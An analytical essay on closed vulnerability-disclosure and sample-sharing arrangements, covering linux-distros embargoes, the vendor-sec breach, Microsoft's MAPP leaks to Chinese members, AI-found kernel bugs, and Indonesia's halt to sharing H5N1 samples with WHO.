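Nine of the 139 reports took more than 15 days. Two of the nine were already public elsewhere when someone posted them to oss-security, and the other seven missed their planned date by one day to seven weeks. The 14-day limit governs what a reporter may ask for, but the list depends on volunteers to chase people who are late. Delay is worse for a real flaw than for a worthless report, which can sit for weeks without harming anyone, because list members know about the flaw past its planned date while everyone else does not.

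Only five reports, under 4%, became public about a day or more before the date first planned. Two of them were Dirty Frag and the kernel flaw of 14 May. In the third case, the reporter had asked for a week's embargo, but the flaw turned out to be public already. In the fourth, the developers of the programming language PHP moved publication forward by a day. The fifth report, about compromised security certificates, stayed private for 20 hours of a planned 14 days. This is a good record for visible leaks, but it cannot rule out hidden ones, because someone who steals a report to break into computers has no reason to publish it.

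### The list that came before

An earlier list gives more cause for concern. For years Linux and BSD distributors shared unpublished flaws through a private list called vendor-sec. In January 2005 the researcher Paul Starzetz published details of a kernel flaw he had reported there. *Linux kernel uselib() privilege elevation, corrected* (Starzetz, 2005) opens with a complaint that somebody had stolen the code he posted to vendor-sec and passed it off so that another researcher, Stefan Esser, was blamed. Starzetz apologised to Esser for having been deceived, but did not say who the thief was. A member could have passed the code on, or an outsider could have been reading a member's mail.

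An intruder ended vendor-sec six years later. On 3 March 2011 its moderator, Marcus Meissner of the Linux company SUSE, announced that someone had broken into the server and had probably been reading the list's email since at least 20 January. In *Vendor-sec hosting and future of closed lists*, Meissner (2011) explained that the machine was old and its administrators no longer had time to keep it secure. Between 80 and 100 people received the messages, so members could also have leaked them. Meissner had closed the intruder's way in and asked whether a closed list was still worth the resentment it caused among people left out.

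About six hours later, Meissner (2011) replied to that announcement, reporting that the attacker had read it, got back into the server and wrecked the installation. He told everyone to regard vendor-sec as "dead and gone". eWeek's *Linux Security Mailing List Infiltrated, Crippled by Hackers* (2011) noted that the stolen mail would have been valuable to criminals because it gave them direct ways to attack systems that had no patch, and that people had got onto the list simply by asking.

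This was the shared-server failure described in the previous section, and it exposed at least five weeks of reports. Several features of linux-distros would limit the damage from a repeat. The list encrypts each member's copy, applicants face public scrutiny, and an intruder who read every new report would usually have at most two weeks to exploit each flaw before its details became public.

None of this made the founder of the successor list very confident. On 1 April 2011, during planning for the new list, someone signing as "Zardoz", the name of an even older closed list for security flaws, jokingly asked for their back door into vendor-sec to be moved to the new server. Solar Designer (2011), writing for Openwall in *Re: Closed list*, replied that history was repeating itself and that the trade-off had not changed, "and we're (maybe) just a little bit wiser now".

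### Do closed lists serve vendors?

A week after Starzetz's complaint, kernel developers were arguing about whether vendor-sec should exist. Torvalds (2005), in *Re: thoughts on kernel security issues*, called it "part of the problem". He argued that software companies could claim nobody had attacked their products before a flaw was announced only because they started counting that day, though attackers might have had working exploits for months. In his view, the companies and the security firms all kept up this pretence, and anyone who spoke early became known as irresponsible. He thought a closed list made the arrangement more attractive because security firms got good publicity for taking part.

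He also rejected the usual argument for delay, that attackers can write an exploit faster than developers can write a fix. He wrote that a fix is almost always easier, and that the one for the flaw Starzetz had reported took four lines of obvious code. He was right about this, but writing the fix is seldom the slow part. As Copy Fail showed, distributors then have to adapt it to the older kernel versions their users run.

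Theodore Ts'o, another senior kernel developer, had been on vendor-sec almost from the start and thought the charge unfair. Replying in the same thread, Ts'o (2005) compared the list with the early days of CERT, an organisation set up to coordinate warnings about security flaws. CERT had still not issued a warning about a flaw in printing software after about nine months, when he stopped checking. He wrote that CERT delayed its warnings to suit the slowest vendor because it depended on vendors to pay its staff, an expense that vendor-sec, an informal mailing list, did not have.

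Ts'o also argued that on vendor-sec, the person who found the flaw decided when to publish. If that person wanted immediate disclosure, the list helped get the word out. In his view, someone offered information on condition that it stay secret for a week could honourably either accept the condition or refuse the information. He added that people who only wanted attention would do better to publish at once with a spectacular demonstration. He thought delays of less than seven to ten days were useful, if only to avoid announcing a flaw late on Christmas Eve, but he opposed delays of six months.

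Torvalds and Ts'o disagreed less than their language suggested. Torvalds conceded that closed lists had advantages. In a passage that Ts'o quoted, he was open to a kernel-only list with a short embargo and stricter rules on disclosure. Linux-distros has ended up close to that position. Its median embargo would have satisfied Ts'o, and its fixed limit stops vendors from extending a delay indefinitely.

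Ts'o's comparison supports Dixit's warning that paying a gatekeeper invites capture. The end of vendor-sec shows the drawback of not paying one, since its unpaid administrators had nobody to please but also no time to maintain the server. Whatever the rules about dates, vendors on the list keep one advantage, because their customers can have a fix on the day of publication, while users of a distribution outside the list have to wait for its developers to start work.

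### Dirty Frag and the meaning of a leak

The early disclosure of the two Dirty Frag flaws in 2026 probably involved no disloyal list member, although it looked more like a betrayal than any other case that year. Kim told the kernel's maintainers about the flaws on 30 April, according to *Dirty Frag* (The Record, 2026). On 5 May a kernel developer, Steffen Klassert, put a fix for one of them into a public code tree. Kim's report reached the closed linux-distros list at 15:01 UTC on 7 May, and the details were on the public oss-security list by 18:59. Members had the report in confidence for just under four hours instead of the planned five days.

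Kim and the list had agreed in advance that the embargo would end and Kim would publish if a third party put the exploit online, according to a timeline by Kim quoted by the Hacker News commenter john_strinlai. An outsider did so, and Kim then published. That was reasonable, since defenders need the details once attackers have them, but the outsider's exploit used only one flaw, while Kim's write-up covered both and included working code. AlmaLinux and Ubuntu had released patches by 8 May, while Debian, SUSE and Amazon were still preparing theirs.

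SiCk, the outsider, worked from Klassert's public fix. Another developer, Brad Spengler, had helped SiCk spot the fix's importance by remarking publicly that the flaw belonged to the same class as Copy Fail. SiCk apologised to Kim and said that undermining Kim's work had never been the intention. James (2026), in *Re: Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, thanked SiCk for correcting the record and added that the episode showed how quickly people now get from a fix to an exploit. SiCk's account covers only one exploit, so it does not rule out a leak by some other route, but nobody has produced evidence of one.

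Whether the embargo leaked depends on the definition. Under Openwall's rules, a leak happens when a member shares or uses information beyond the permitted limits, and no member is known to have done so. Some commenters on Hacker News argued that the kernel developers had revealed the secret themselves by publishing the fix. Openwall's rules partly support that view, because the list normally treats a flaw as public once a fix is in a public repository. It makes an exception for kernel flaws that the kernel security team has just handled, on the theory that a fix with an uninformative description may go unnoticed for a few days. In the case of Dirty Frag, someone noticed the fix within two days.

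Without SiCk's statement, people would have suspected the subscribers, who had received the report that same day. Expelling one of them would not have made the next embargo safer. Keeping the fix private until distributors were ready would have helped more, but kernel developers review and merge code in public, and their security team allows only short delays.

### When many people can find the same flaw

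On 28 April 2026, the day before Copy Fail became public, a discussion began on oss-security about whether embargoes still make sense. Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, described a flood of reports from researchers using large language models to find flaws. He was tempted to assume that anyone else could easily find the same flaws, and to stop handling those reports in secret. Jacob Bachmeyer agreed, saying developers should consider such flaws already public. Clemens Lang reported that independent groups were submitting the same flaw while it was still under embargo. Kroah-Hartman (2026), in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, saw this in the kernel too, where duplicates arrived within the few days it took to merge a fix.

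On 6 May, Torvalds proposed a rule that any security bug found with ordinary AI tools should count as public, since a bug that anyone can find with standard software "IS NOT SECRET". Willy Tarreau, a developer on the kernel's security team, mostly agreed. In *Documentation: security-bugs*, Tarreau (2026) wrote that he had seen up to three reports of one flaw within two days. But he called the claim only 99.9% true, because skill with the tools matters and luck matters even more. He wanted to leave room for the rare researcher whose work nobody else was likely to repeat, though that was difficult because most reporters believed they were such researchers.

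*Re: security-bugs: new updates covering triage and AI* (Tarreau, 2026) shows that the kernel documentation's maintainer had accepted a set of changes on AI-assisted reports by 12 May. Under the new rules, anyone who used AI to find a bug must treat it as public, because such bugs tend to reach the team from several people at once, often on the same day. They must also not publish the code that triggers the bug, but give it privately to maintainers who ask. The rule against publishing the code weakens the claim that these flaws are already public, since withholding it would protect nobody if every attacker already knew about them. Some attackers will have found a given flaw, but most will not, and an announcement shows the rest where to look.

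How much secrecy remains depends on how often outsiders rediscover flaws. If they find a flaw once every ten days on average, a seven-day embargo has only an even chance of ending before they do, according to the leak formula in the previous section. Early disclosures on linux-distros in 2026 were far rarer than that, which suggests either that reports to the list are harder to duplicate than the many the kernel team receives, or that people who find a duplicate usually report it quietly. The second explanation would not be reassuring, because a criminal who found the same flaw would also keep quiet.

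Kroah-Hartman has a further objection that does not depend on AI finding bugs. In *So CopyFail CVE-2026-31431 is a thing* (2026), a discussion on the social network Mastodon, he wrote that "all early-disclosure lists are leaks", since governments would not otherwise allow them to exist. He also asked why the members of linux-distros deserved a warning that other Linux users did not get. The compulsion model in the previous section makes the first point plausible in principle, and outsiders did read one such list, vendor-sec, for weeks. But Kroah-Hartman gave no example of a government obtaining a report from linux-distros, and his argument about what governments allow would apply to almost any private channel.

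In the same Mastodon discussion, a member of Debian's security team wrote that the team had learned about Copy Fail when everybody else did and would have liked a warning, partly so that it could help adapt the fix to older kernels. Debian acted quickly once it knew. The new kernel version appeared at 11:16 UTC on 30 April, and a volunteer had released the update by 20:05. Another participant, zmanion, proposed giving distributors a week's notice of any clearly dangerous bug, arguing that a handful of large distributions cover most users and that a leak would be no worse than giving no notice.

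The proposal is strongest in cases like Copy Fail, where the fix had been public for weeks. Distributors would have learned from a private warning which of many fixes was urgent, and attackers would have learned little if the warning had leaked, because they could already study the fix. The proposal is weaker before any fix exists, when a leak could give attackers information they could not have worked out themselves.

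Some kernel developers now rely on the number of fixes to hide the important ones. Tarreau wrote in the oss-security debate that he had predicted months earlier that embargoes would end, and that he removed revealing details from the descriptions of fixes before releasing them. Yves-Alexis Perez of Debian objected that this also hides the fixes from distributors, who don't have time to study every change in every project and do miss some. Kroah-Hartman pointed Perez to the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, under which, by his account, projects will have to report their security fixes from the end of 2027, so distributors could follow the EU's feed instead. Distributors will be without that feed for a year or more. Relying on it would also replace a small private list with a legal duty to report to a public authority, whose collection of reports would be a valuable target for attackers.

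The quarrel between the kernel team and linux-distros is older than AI tools. The Linux news site LWN mentions embargoes that went wrong in 2018 and 2021. One cause is that the two groups count their delays from different events. According to the kernel documentation, the kernel team's delay of up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, starts when a fix is ready. The 14 days on linux-distros start with the first message, whether or not a fix exists. The documentation therefore advises reporters not to contact the list until the maintainers have accepted a fix. Emily Shepherd, a critic of the process, argued after Copy Fail that the wording would discourage many organisations from warning distributors at all. Kroah-Hartman (2026) replied in a later post to *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* that this was the intention, because contacting the list caused more trouble than it was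 worth.

Shepherd also objected that the kernel team trusts every official maintainer with security reports, whereas most organisations would tell only those who need to know. Kroah-Hartman replied that the people responsible for the code are the ones who can fix it, and that confining the work to a tiny group would be slower and less secure. He has a point about fixing flaws, but Shepherd's main complaint was that volunteers who regard their work as finished leave an outside researcher to decide whether anyone warns the distributors, as happened with Copy Fail.

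Researchers have not taken Kroah-Hartman's advice. Of the 139 reports in Openwall's log, 17 concerned the Linux kernel, and 13 of those arrived after the kernel's rule on AI-found bugs took effect. Most of the 13 had embargoes of around five days or less. BIND and Unbound, two projects that make software for looking up internet addresses, also kept warning linux-distros throughout 2026, usually one or two days ahead, although Coopersmith (2026), in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, listed them with PowerDNS among the projects that seemed to be giving up on secrecy for AI-found flaws. Over the same year, the number of flaws in a BIND announcement rose from one in January to 14 in September. A day or two is enough for a distributor to prepare an update and gives outsiders little time to find the same flaws.

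GNOME, which makes a desktop for Linux, chose a longer compromise, cutting the time its developers have before publication from 90 days to 30 for bugs reported from 1 August 2026. *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* (GNOME, 2026) explains that developers either fix a bug within about three weeks or never fix it, so most of the 90 days achieved nothing. Publication sometimes helped by prompting people outside the regular team to attempt a fix. The new limit applies whether or not AI found the bug, because reporters rarely disclose AI use and reports made without AI have become unusual. GNOME considered the kernel's approach of immediate disclosure "pretty extreme" and unkind to maintainers, who might feel they had to drop everything.

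Even a 30-day rule needs someone to enforce it. One person had tracked GNOME's security reports since 2020 on a wiki page updated by hand. They announced in the same post that they were tired of the job and would take no new reports from 1 November. Nobody had yet agreed to take over.

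## Advance exploit details for vetted security companies

Security companies that do not make an operating system cannot join linux-distros, but many get a similar warning from Microsoft. The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) gives makers of antivirus software and other defensive products details of flaws in Microsoft's software before the company releases patches, usually on the second Tuesday of the month, known as Patch Tuesday. Before MAPP began in 2008, attackers and defenders waited for that day and raced to find the flaws by studying the patches, according to a Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral in April 2021. A MAPP member can have its product ready to block attacks when the patch appears, which protects customers who are slow to install it.

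Microsoft (2009) reported that Sourcefire, a network-security company, used to need about eight hours to reverse-engineer a flaw, write a test exploit and build a way of detecting attacks. With MAPP's advance details, it needed about two. MAPP had 47 members then, 81 by April 2021 and around 100 by 2025, according to The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025). Each member is a company, so the number of people who could leak a flaw is larger than the number of members.

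### Terms of membership

A company joins MAPP by signing a non-disclosure agreement, and the published criteria do not require anyone to vouch for it. It must sell security products or services that protect Microsoft's customers, write its own protections, and show that it can keep Microsoft's data safe until release. It may not sell tools for attacking networks, and Microsoft includes in this ban the penetration-testing tools that companies use to probe their own defences. It must also disclose any obligation to report flaws to a third party. MAPP now has four tiers.

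| Tier | Notice before Patch Tuesday | Intended members |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | Companies subject to compulsory-disclosure laws |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Companies with no such duty |
| ANS (Advance Notification Service) | 5 days | Experienced members that share threat data and deploy protections effectively |
| Validate | Not published | Invited members that test Microsoft's guidance |

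Microsoft also says in the same rules that all newcomers start in the Entry tier, which conflicts with its statement that those without a reporting duty start in Entry+.

Ten days after each Patch Tuesday, members must send Microsoft feedback on the data it gave them. At 30 days, they must list the flaws they built protections for and supply data on how those protections performed. Microsoft can use these reports to identify a company that collects the details and does nothing with them. The reports are much less useful for catching a company that builds good protections but also passes the details to attackers, because it can still report good results.

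Members that miss the programme's minimum objectives face suspension and possibly expulsion. Microsoft can also remove a company for breaking its contract, which forbids taking part in attacks. Microsoft has sole discretion over membership, whereas applicants to linux-distros argue their case in public. Microsoft publishes members' names but not their tiers, so outsiders investigating a suspected leak cannot tell which members knew about a flaw first.

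### The leak Microsoft confirmed

The Italian researcher Luigi Auriemma found a flaw in Remote Desktop Protocol, the Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely. In May 2011 he sold code demonstrating the flaw to the Zero Day Initiative, which then belonged to Hewlett-Packard. Redmondmag's *Windows RDP Exploit Code Possibly Leaked by Microsoft Partner* (2012) reports that Hewlett-Packard passed the code to Microsoft, whose staff turned Auriemma's data packet into a working program that November.

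Microsoft released the patch on 13 March 2012, and exploit code appeared publicly two days later. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Auriemma recognised in it a packet he had written and given only to the Zero Day Initiative. The likely sources were therefore Microsoft, the companies in MAPP, and the Zero Day Initiative, which denied responsibility. In *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020*, Wee (2012) acknowledged for Microsoft that the details appeared to match what MAPP members had received.

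In May, Wee announced in *MAPP Update* that Microsoft had removed Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese member, for breaking its non-disclosure agreement. This is the only one of the three suspected leaks for which Microsoft has publicly blamed a member. Network Computing's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor After Windows Exploit Leak* noted that Microsoft would not explain how it had traced DPTech or what DPTech had done. The breach could therefore have been a sale, a favour or carelessness. Auriemma's packet inadvertently showed where the code had come from, but if every member received the same packet, it could not have identified DPTech without other evidence.

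The damage was probably modest. The patch was already out when the code became public, and the code could crash a machine but not take control of it.

### The Exchange attacks of 2021

The next case was much more harmful, but the evidence of a leak is weaker. Attackers used four flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server, to break into more than 60,000 systems. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2021), a researcher at the security company DEVCORE reported two of the flaws to Microsoft on 5 January, but another company, Volexity, later found attack traffic from 3 January. The first attackers cannot have learned of the flaws from MAPP, because Microsoft did not yet know about them.

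Suspicion of MAPP therefore centres on late February, when a limited campaign became global. Microsoft told MAPP's top tier about the problem around 18 February, according to four unnamed people familiar with its investigation, cited by Bloomberg. On 26 and 27 February attackers began scanning the internet and planting backdoors in any vulnerable server they found. Microsoft brought the patch forward by a week, to 2 March. Several security companies concluded that tools used in this second wave resembled demonstration code Microsoft had sent to members the week before, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting summarised by SiliconANGLE (2021).

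Bloomberg's sources said the inquiry had focused on at least two Chinese companies. Microsoft said publicly only that it had seen "no indications" of a leak from inside the company and that a guilty member would face consequences, according to Gizmodo. It would not disclose whether any Chinese members had received the code. The Wire China's 2025 account of the programme mentions no expulsion over the attacks.

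The attackers may also have sped up without inside help. The security researcher Nick Weaver, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the Chinese Zero-Day Microsoft Exchange Hack*, thought that they either knew or guessed their exploits would soon be worthless. A guess would have been reasonable after seven weeks of attacks, particularly since Trend Micro had published a post in January about backdoors planted through Exchange, although it blamed an older flaw. A guess would not explain the similar code, however. If the resemblance was real, somebody probably leaked the code, but DEVCORE and Microsoft had also held exploit code, and similarity alone cannot show which holder it came from.

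Marking each member's copy differently could have settled the question. One of Bloomberg's sources said Microsoft had previously watermarked code it shared, though it was unclear whether the February material had watermarks.

### SharePoint in July 2025

In mid-May 2025 the Vietnamese researcher Dinh Ho Anh Khoa broke into SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, at a hacking contest in Berlin run by Trend Micro. Attackers were using the flaws he exploited before Microsoft released its patch in July. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* quotes Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative for the dates of the notices to the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP).

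| Date | Days from the patch | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 24 June | −14 | First notice to MAPP members |
| 3 July | −5 | Second notice |
| 7 July | −1 | Third notice, and the first known attacks |
| 8 July | 0 | Patch released, which attackers soon got round |
| 18 July | +10 | One group starts deploying ransomware |
| 21 July | +13 | Complete fixes released |

Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) dates the first attempts to 7 July and attributes attacks to two Chinese state groups, Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon, and a third group that the company believed, with moderate confidence, to be based in China. The security company Check Point also saw attempts that day, against a major Western government, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft pins on-prem SharePoint attacks on Chinese threat actors*. Paganini's *After SharePoint attacks,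 Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (2025) puts the number of victims at over 400 servers, while TechRadar's *Microsoft restricts access to its cyber early warning systems for some Chinese firms* puts it at up to 400 organisations. The victims included the US agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons.

Childs was sure there had been a leak and thought a MAPP member was the most likely source. Attackers had struck the day before the patch was released, with an exploit that also bypassed it. Experts who spoke to The Wire China also found it suspicious that several groups had attacked at once.

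The timing suggests that the attackers may have had help. If outsiders had found the flaws unaided and were equally likely to start attacking on any day between the contest and the patch, they would have had about a 2% chance of starting on the last day. But attackers do not choose dates at random. The contest had revealed that SharePoint had a serious flaw, the date of Patch Tuesday is known in advance, and anyone holding an exploit has reason to use it before a patch arrives.

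If there was a leak, the timing of the notices also narrows the list of suspects. The second and third notices match the five days and 24 hours that Microsoft's earlier rules gave to ANS and entry-level members. If the leak came from a company first told on 7 July, someone would have had to receive the details and turn them into attacks within hours, compared with almost two weeks if the company was told on 24 June. Microsoft has not disclosed which tiers its Chinese members were in.

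The attackers could have obtained the exploit in other ways. Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable pointed out that the researcher Soroush Dalili had reproduced it with help from Google's Gemini model, and that the attackers might have done something similar. Slashdot's *Did a Vendor's Leak Help Attackers Exploit Microsoft's SharePoint Servers?* quotes both Narang and Childs. Dalili's success would be weaker evidence for this if he relied on the patch or on published details, which nobody had on 7 July. ProPublica found that engineers in China had maintained the affected version of SharePoint for Microsoft, so the information might have leaked from inside Microsoft. Childs's employer had run the contest and presumably knew the details too. Microsoft later admitted that the patch was incomplete, so the attackers may not have needed inside knowledge to get round it.

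A leak from MAPP remains a reasonable suspicion, but Microsoft has not confirmed one. The company said it would review the incident as part of its standard process, and Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025) cited unnamed people as saying that the review covered MAPP. Some later accounts went further than this evidence. Windows Central wrote that Microsoft had evidently found leaks, and *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), from the Washington research institute FDD, said the company's new restrictions appeared to confirm that Beijing was passing MAPP data to hackers. A company might impose such restrictions because the risk had become too high, even if it had not found a leak.

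### Six hours and no exploit code

The restrictions took effect in July 2025, and Microsoft made them public on 20 August. A spokesperson told Bloomberg (*Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws*, 2025) that they apply to members in countries, including China, where companies must report flaws to their governments. Initial reports said these members would get a general written description at the same time as the patch. Under the current rules, they get general information six hours before the patch and never get proof-of-concept code.

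This approach spares Microsoft from proving who leaked. It also treats careful and disloyal companies in the same country alike, which harms their customers. If Sourcefire's old figures are still roughly right, a company without detailed guidance needs about eight hours to build a protection, so six hours' notice may not be enough to have one ready for Patch Tuesday.

Microsoft did not expel MAPP's Chinese members. The Wire China counted at least 19 of them in 2025, and at least ten were still on Microsoft's partner list in November 2026. Their products protect Microsoft's users in China. Adam Kozy, a consultant on Chinese cybersecurity, argued that their membership also gives the United States a better view of what China can do.

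Microsoft also has a commercial interest here. China provides only about 2% of its revenue, but Robert Potter, whose company advises the US and Australian governments, suggested that hopes of earning more could influence what Microsoft discloses. That would be a form of capture, because users elsewhere would bear the risk of a policy that helps Microsoft's sales. Potter gave no evidence that this motive had affected any decision. Government action can also lead Microsoft to restrict access. It removed Huawei from MAPP in 2019 and Qihoo 360 in 2020 after the United States imposed export controls on them, although it had recently ranked Qihoo 360 among the program's top contributors.

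### When the law overrides a promise

A member that breaks a non-disclosure agreement risks a lawsuit as well as expulsion. The agreement does little to help when members are under the kind of state compulsion described earlier, because a court in a member's own country is unlikely to punish a company for obeying the law.

In 2021 three Chinese agencies issued a joint regulation that requires makers of network products to report flaws in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovery. It only encourages others to report, so an antivirus company that hears about a Windows flaw from Microsoft may have no clear duty to do so. The Wire China describes the regulation more broadly, as requiring the industry to report every flaw. Dakota Cary, a consultant at the security company SentinelOne, found that the Ministry of State Security, China's foreign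 intelligence service, can see what companies submit.

A vetted company may still be under pressure to share what it receives. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires companies to assist intelligence work. Twelve of the 19 Chinese MAPP members that The Wire China identified were also official "technical support units" for a national database of flaws run by the Ministry of State Security. Ten of the twelve were in its top tier, whose members submit at least 20 flaws a year, including at least three critical ones. A company could meet that quota from its own research, and nobody has shown that any member used MAPP notices to fill it. But the arrangement gives companies that receive Microsoft's notices an ongoing reason to supply flaws to an intelligence service.

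In 2017 the security company Recorded Future concluded that the ministry had probably passed serious flaws to its hackers and delayed publishing them. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups had made more use of previously unknown flaws since the regulation took effect. Neither finding shows that a particular flaw went from a MAPP member to an attack.

The 48-hour deadline by itself is a problem mainly when companies get longer notice. A company told five days or two weeks ahead could have to report the flaw while it was still secret, but one told 24 hours ahead could wait until the patch was public and still meet the deadline. Cutting the notice to six hours guards against a different risk, that a company reports earlier than required or an official asks for the details.

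The European Union also makes companies report flaws, and its first deadline is shorter. A manufacturer has to report a flaw in its product only once it learns that somebody is exploiting it. Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act then gives it 24 hours to send an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notification, and 14 days after a fix is available for a final report. The Act set 11 September 2026 as the start of these duties. Reports go to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The team can delay passing a report on to its counterparts if wider circulation would be dangerous.

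Under the Act, a European antivirus company would not have to report a Windows flaw it learned about through MAPP, so its promise to Microsoft would rarely conflict with its legal duties. The Act still creates some risk, because a manufacturer may have to report a flaw before it has a patch, and a flaw known to one group of attackers is valuable to all the others. Microsoft's phrase about countries where companies must report flaws to their governments could, read literally, cover the EU as well, but the important question for MAPP is whether a member must hand over what Microsoft tells it.

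### An older circle of antivirus researchers

Antivirus researchers have long exchanged live virus samples through more personal arrangements. The Computer Antivirus Research Organization (CARO), which began around 1990, is an informal group of individuals, many of whom have worked for competing companies. Membership belongs to the person, so an employer cannot give a departing member's place to someone the others have never met, whereas a company in MAPP can reassign the work to any of its staff.

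CARO has published nothing like Openwall's log, so its long survival is poor evidence of how well it kept samples from outsiders. Its task was also easier in one respect, because a virus that is already spreading is not much of a secret, while an exploit for an unpatched flaw loses most of its defensive value once attackers have it. Personal vetting also does not solve the problem Microsoft faced in China, since a government can pressure a researcher as easily as it can pressure a company.

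## Exchange of pathogen samples between laboratories

Microbiologists were exchanging live pathogen samples with trusted colleagues long before CARO existed. They use the samples to track how a disease is changing, test whether drugs still work against it and decide which vaccine to make. Sending a sample takes longer than sending exploit code because someone has to pack it, ship it and sign for it. But a laboratory that receives one vial can grow more, and a stray vial can't be made harmless with a software patch, as exploit code can.

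### From a favour to a contract

In the simplest exchange, a scientist who needs a particular strain writes to one who has it. The holder decides whether to send it, usually based on the requester's published work or whether a mutual colleague vouches for them. Often the only record is an email and a shipping document.

Many institutions also require a material transfer agreement, a contract that sets out what the recipient may do with the sample, whether they may pass it on, who owns any resulting inventions and who is liable if something goes wrong. A court can enforce the agreement, though normally only against whoever signed it. Irwin reports in *Indonesia, H5N1, and Global Health Diplomacy* that by 2009 governments negotiating a standard agreement for influenza viruses were stuck on whether it would bind a third party who got the sample from the recipient, and on what the supplier could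 do if the recipient used the sample for another purpose. A contract can address the first problem by forbidding the recipient to share the sample until the next laboratory has signed too. The second is harder because a supplier rarely knows what happens in someone else's laboratory.

A scientist can also order from a reference collection, such as the American Type Culture Collection or Britain's National Collection of Type Cultures. Researchers deposit strains there, and the staff verify each strain's identity, store it and supply it to institutions they have checked. The original holder no longer has to judge every request, and newcomers can get strains without having contacts in the field. But the staff know applicants mainly through paperwork. In many countries, a laboratory also needs a government licence to hold the most dangerous pathogens, however it gets them.

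### The influenza network

These routes suit occasional requests, but influenza changes so fast that vaccine makers need fresh viruses from around the world every year. Since the mid-20th century, the World Health Organization (WHO) has coordinated a network of laboratories to supply these viruses.

National influenza centres collect viruses from patients in their countries and send some to WHO collaborating centres for closer analysis. Irwin counted four collaborating centres doing this work in 2010, in Britain, the United States, Japan and Australia. A WHO committee then judges which strains are most likely to spread in the coming months, and manufacturers start making vaccine against them.

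A country's health ministry nominates its national centre and WHO recognises it, according to *Discussing the Drawbacks of the Implementation of Access and Benefit Sharing*. In effect, a state vouches for each laboratory, so the network can grow far beyond people who know each other. It had 88 national centres by the early 1990s, according to *65 years of influenza surveillance by a World Health Organization‐coordinated global network*, and 151 in 127 countries by 2023.

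For most of its history, the network had hardly any legal basis. *The WHO global influenza surveillance and response system (GISRS)* describes it as "largely informal" and based on trust, with participating laboratories understanding their roles well enough. No treaty required countries to send samples. The arrangement lasted for decades because sharing was little burden and gave every country some warning of influenza threats.

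Manufacturers made about 250 to 300 million doses of flu vaccine in a typical year, and most went to people in rich countries, as Garrett and Fidler (2007) point out in *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*. This unequal distribution caused little trouble while the viruses were ordinary seasonal ones. It became hard to defend when H5N1, a much deadlier bird flu, began killing people in countries that could expect almost none of the vaccine.

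### How Indonesia stopped sharing

Indonesia identified H5N1 in poultry in December 2003 and reported its first human case in 2005. By the end of 2007 it had recorded 116 human cases, more than any other country, and over 80% of the patients had died. It had been routinely sending samples to WHO's influenza surveillance network when it learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without its knowledge or consent. WHO also acknowledged that people had sought patents on modified versions of H5N1 viruses from the network without asking the countries that had supplied the viruses.

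Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 samples. Fidler (2008), in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, dates the decision to the end of 2006, and Irwin dates the halt to January 2007.

Indonesia and WHO issued a joint statement in February, but it did not settle the dispute. After talks in Jakarta in March, Indonesia announced that it would resume sharing samples. WHO had promised to help increase vaccine production in poorer countries and to write down what its laboratories could do with samples, including when they could pass them to companies. That spring, Indonesia and five other countries were also promised a total of $18 million to help them make their own vaccine. The network received three samples, and in May a medical journal announced in a headline that the dispute was over.

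On 23 May 2007, after last-minute negotiations, WHO's member states passed a resolution calling for timely sharing of viruses and fair sharing of the benefits. They left the terms to working groups, the first of which met in Singapore that summer and failed to agree on any. Indonesia sent some samples in September, but in November it demanded a standard transfer agreement for every sample leaving the country. The agreement would allow recipients to use the virus only for diagnosis, and anyone who wanted to make a vaccine from it would need permission from the country of origin. The United States opposed such agreements, arguing that the benefits Indonesia wanted would give companies less reason to develop new vaccines.

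In spring 2008 Indonesia banned a US Navy medical unit that had analysed samples in Jakarta for decades. The two governments had failed to renew the unit's agreement, again because they could not settle the terms for transferring samples. Indonesia started publishing the genetic sequences of its viruses that May, but Irwin writes that in 2009 it sent the network no samples, even of the swine flu then causing a pandemic.

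### Sovereignty, and the danger to everyone else

*Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism* (2008) sets out the three principles behind Indonesia's position: a country's sovereignty over biological material found in its territory, openness about how the global system works, and fairness between rich and poor countries. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, asked why a country like hers should keep sharing viruses. The countries hit hardest by a disease supplied the viruses and then had to pay for vaccines made from them, if they could get any, while companies elsewhere profited. Indonesia also could not find out exactly where its samples went, because no document explained the role of each laboratory that handled them.

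Indonesia also had a respectable legal case. The network was not based on a treaty, and the international health regulations then in force dated from 1969 and did not cover influenza. Indonesia relied on the Convention on Biological Diversity, under which a country controls access to its genetic resources and others need its informed consent to use them. Revised health regulations took effect in June 2007, but they require governments to give WHO "public health information", a term that does not clearly cover virus samples.

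The US delegation interpreted the new regulations differently and told WHO's members that every country had to share samples promptly and without preconditions. Margaret Chan, then head of WHO, also thought that a country withholding bird flu viruses would be failing its obligations. Fidler, a lawyer, infers a duty to share samples for surveillance from the purpose of the regulations, though he admits that they never mention samples. He is also unpersuaded by the appeal to the biodiversity convention. He argues that it protects plants and animals that a country has looked after and wants to keep, whereas H5N1 had invaded Indonesia and everybody, including Indonesians, wanted to be rid of it.

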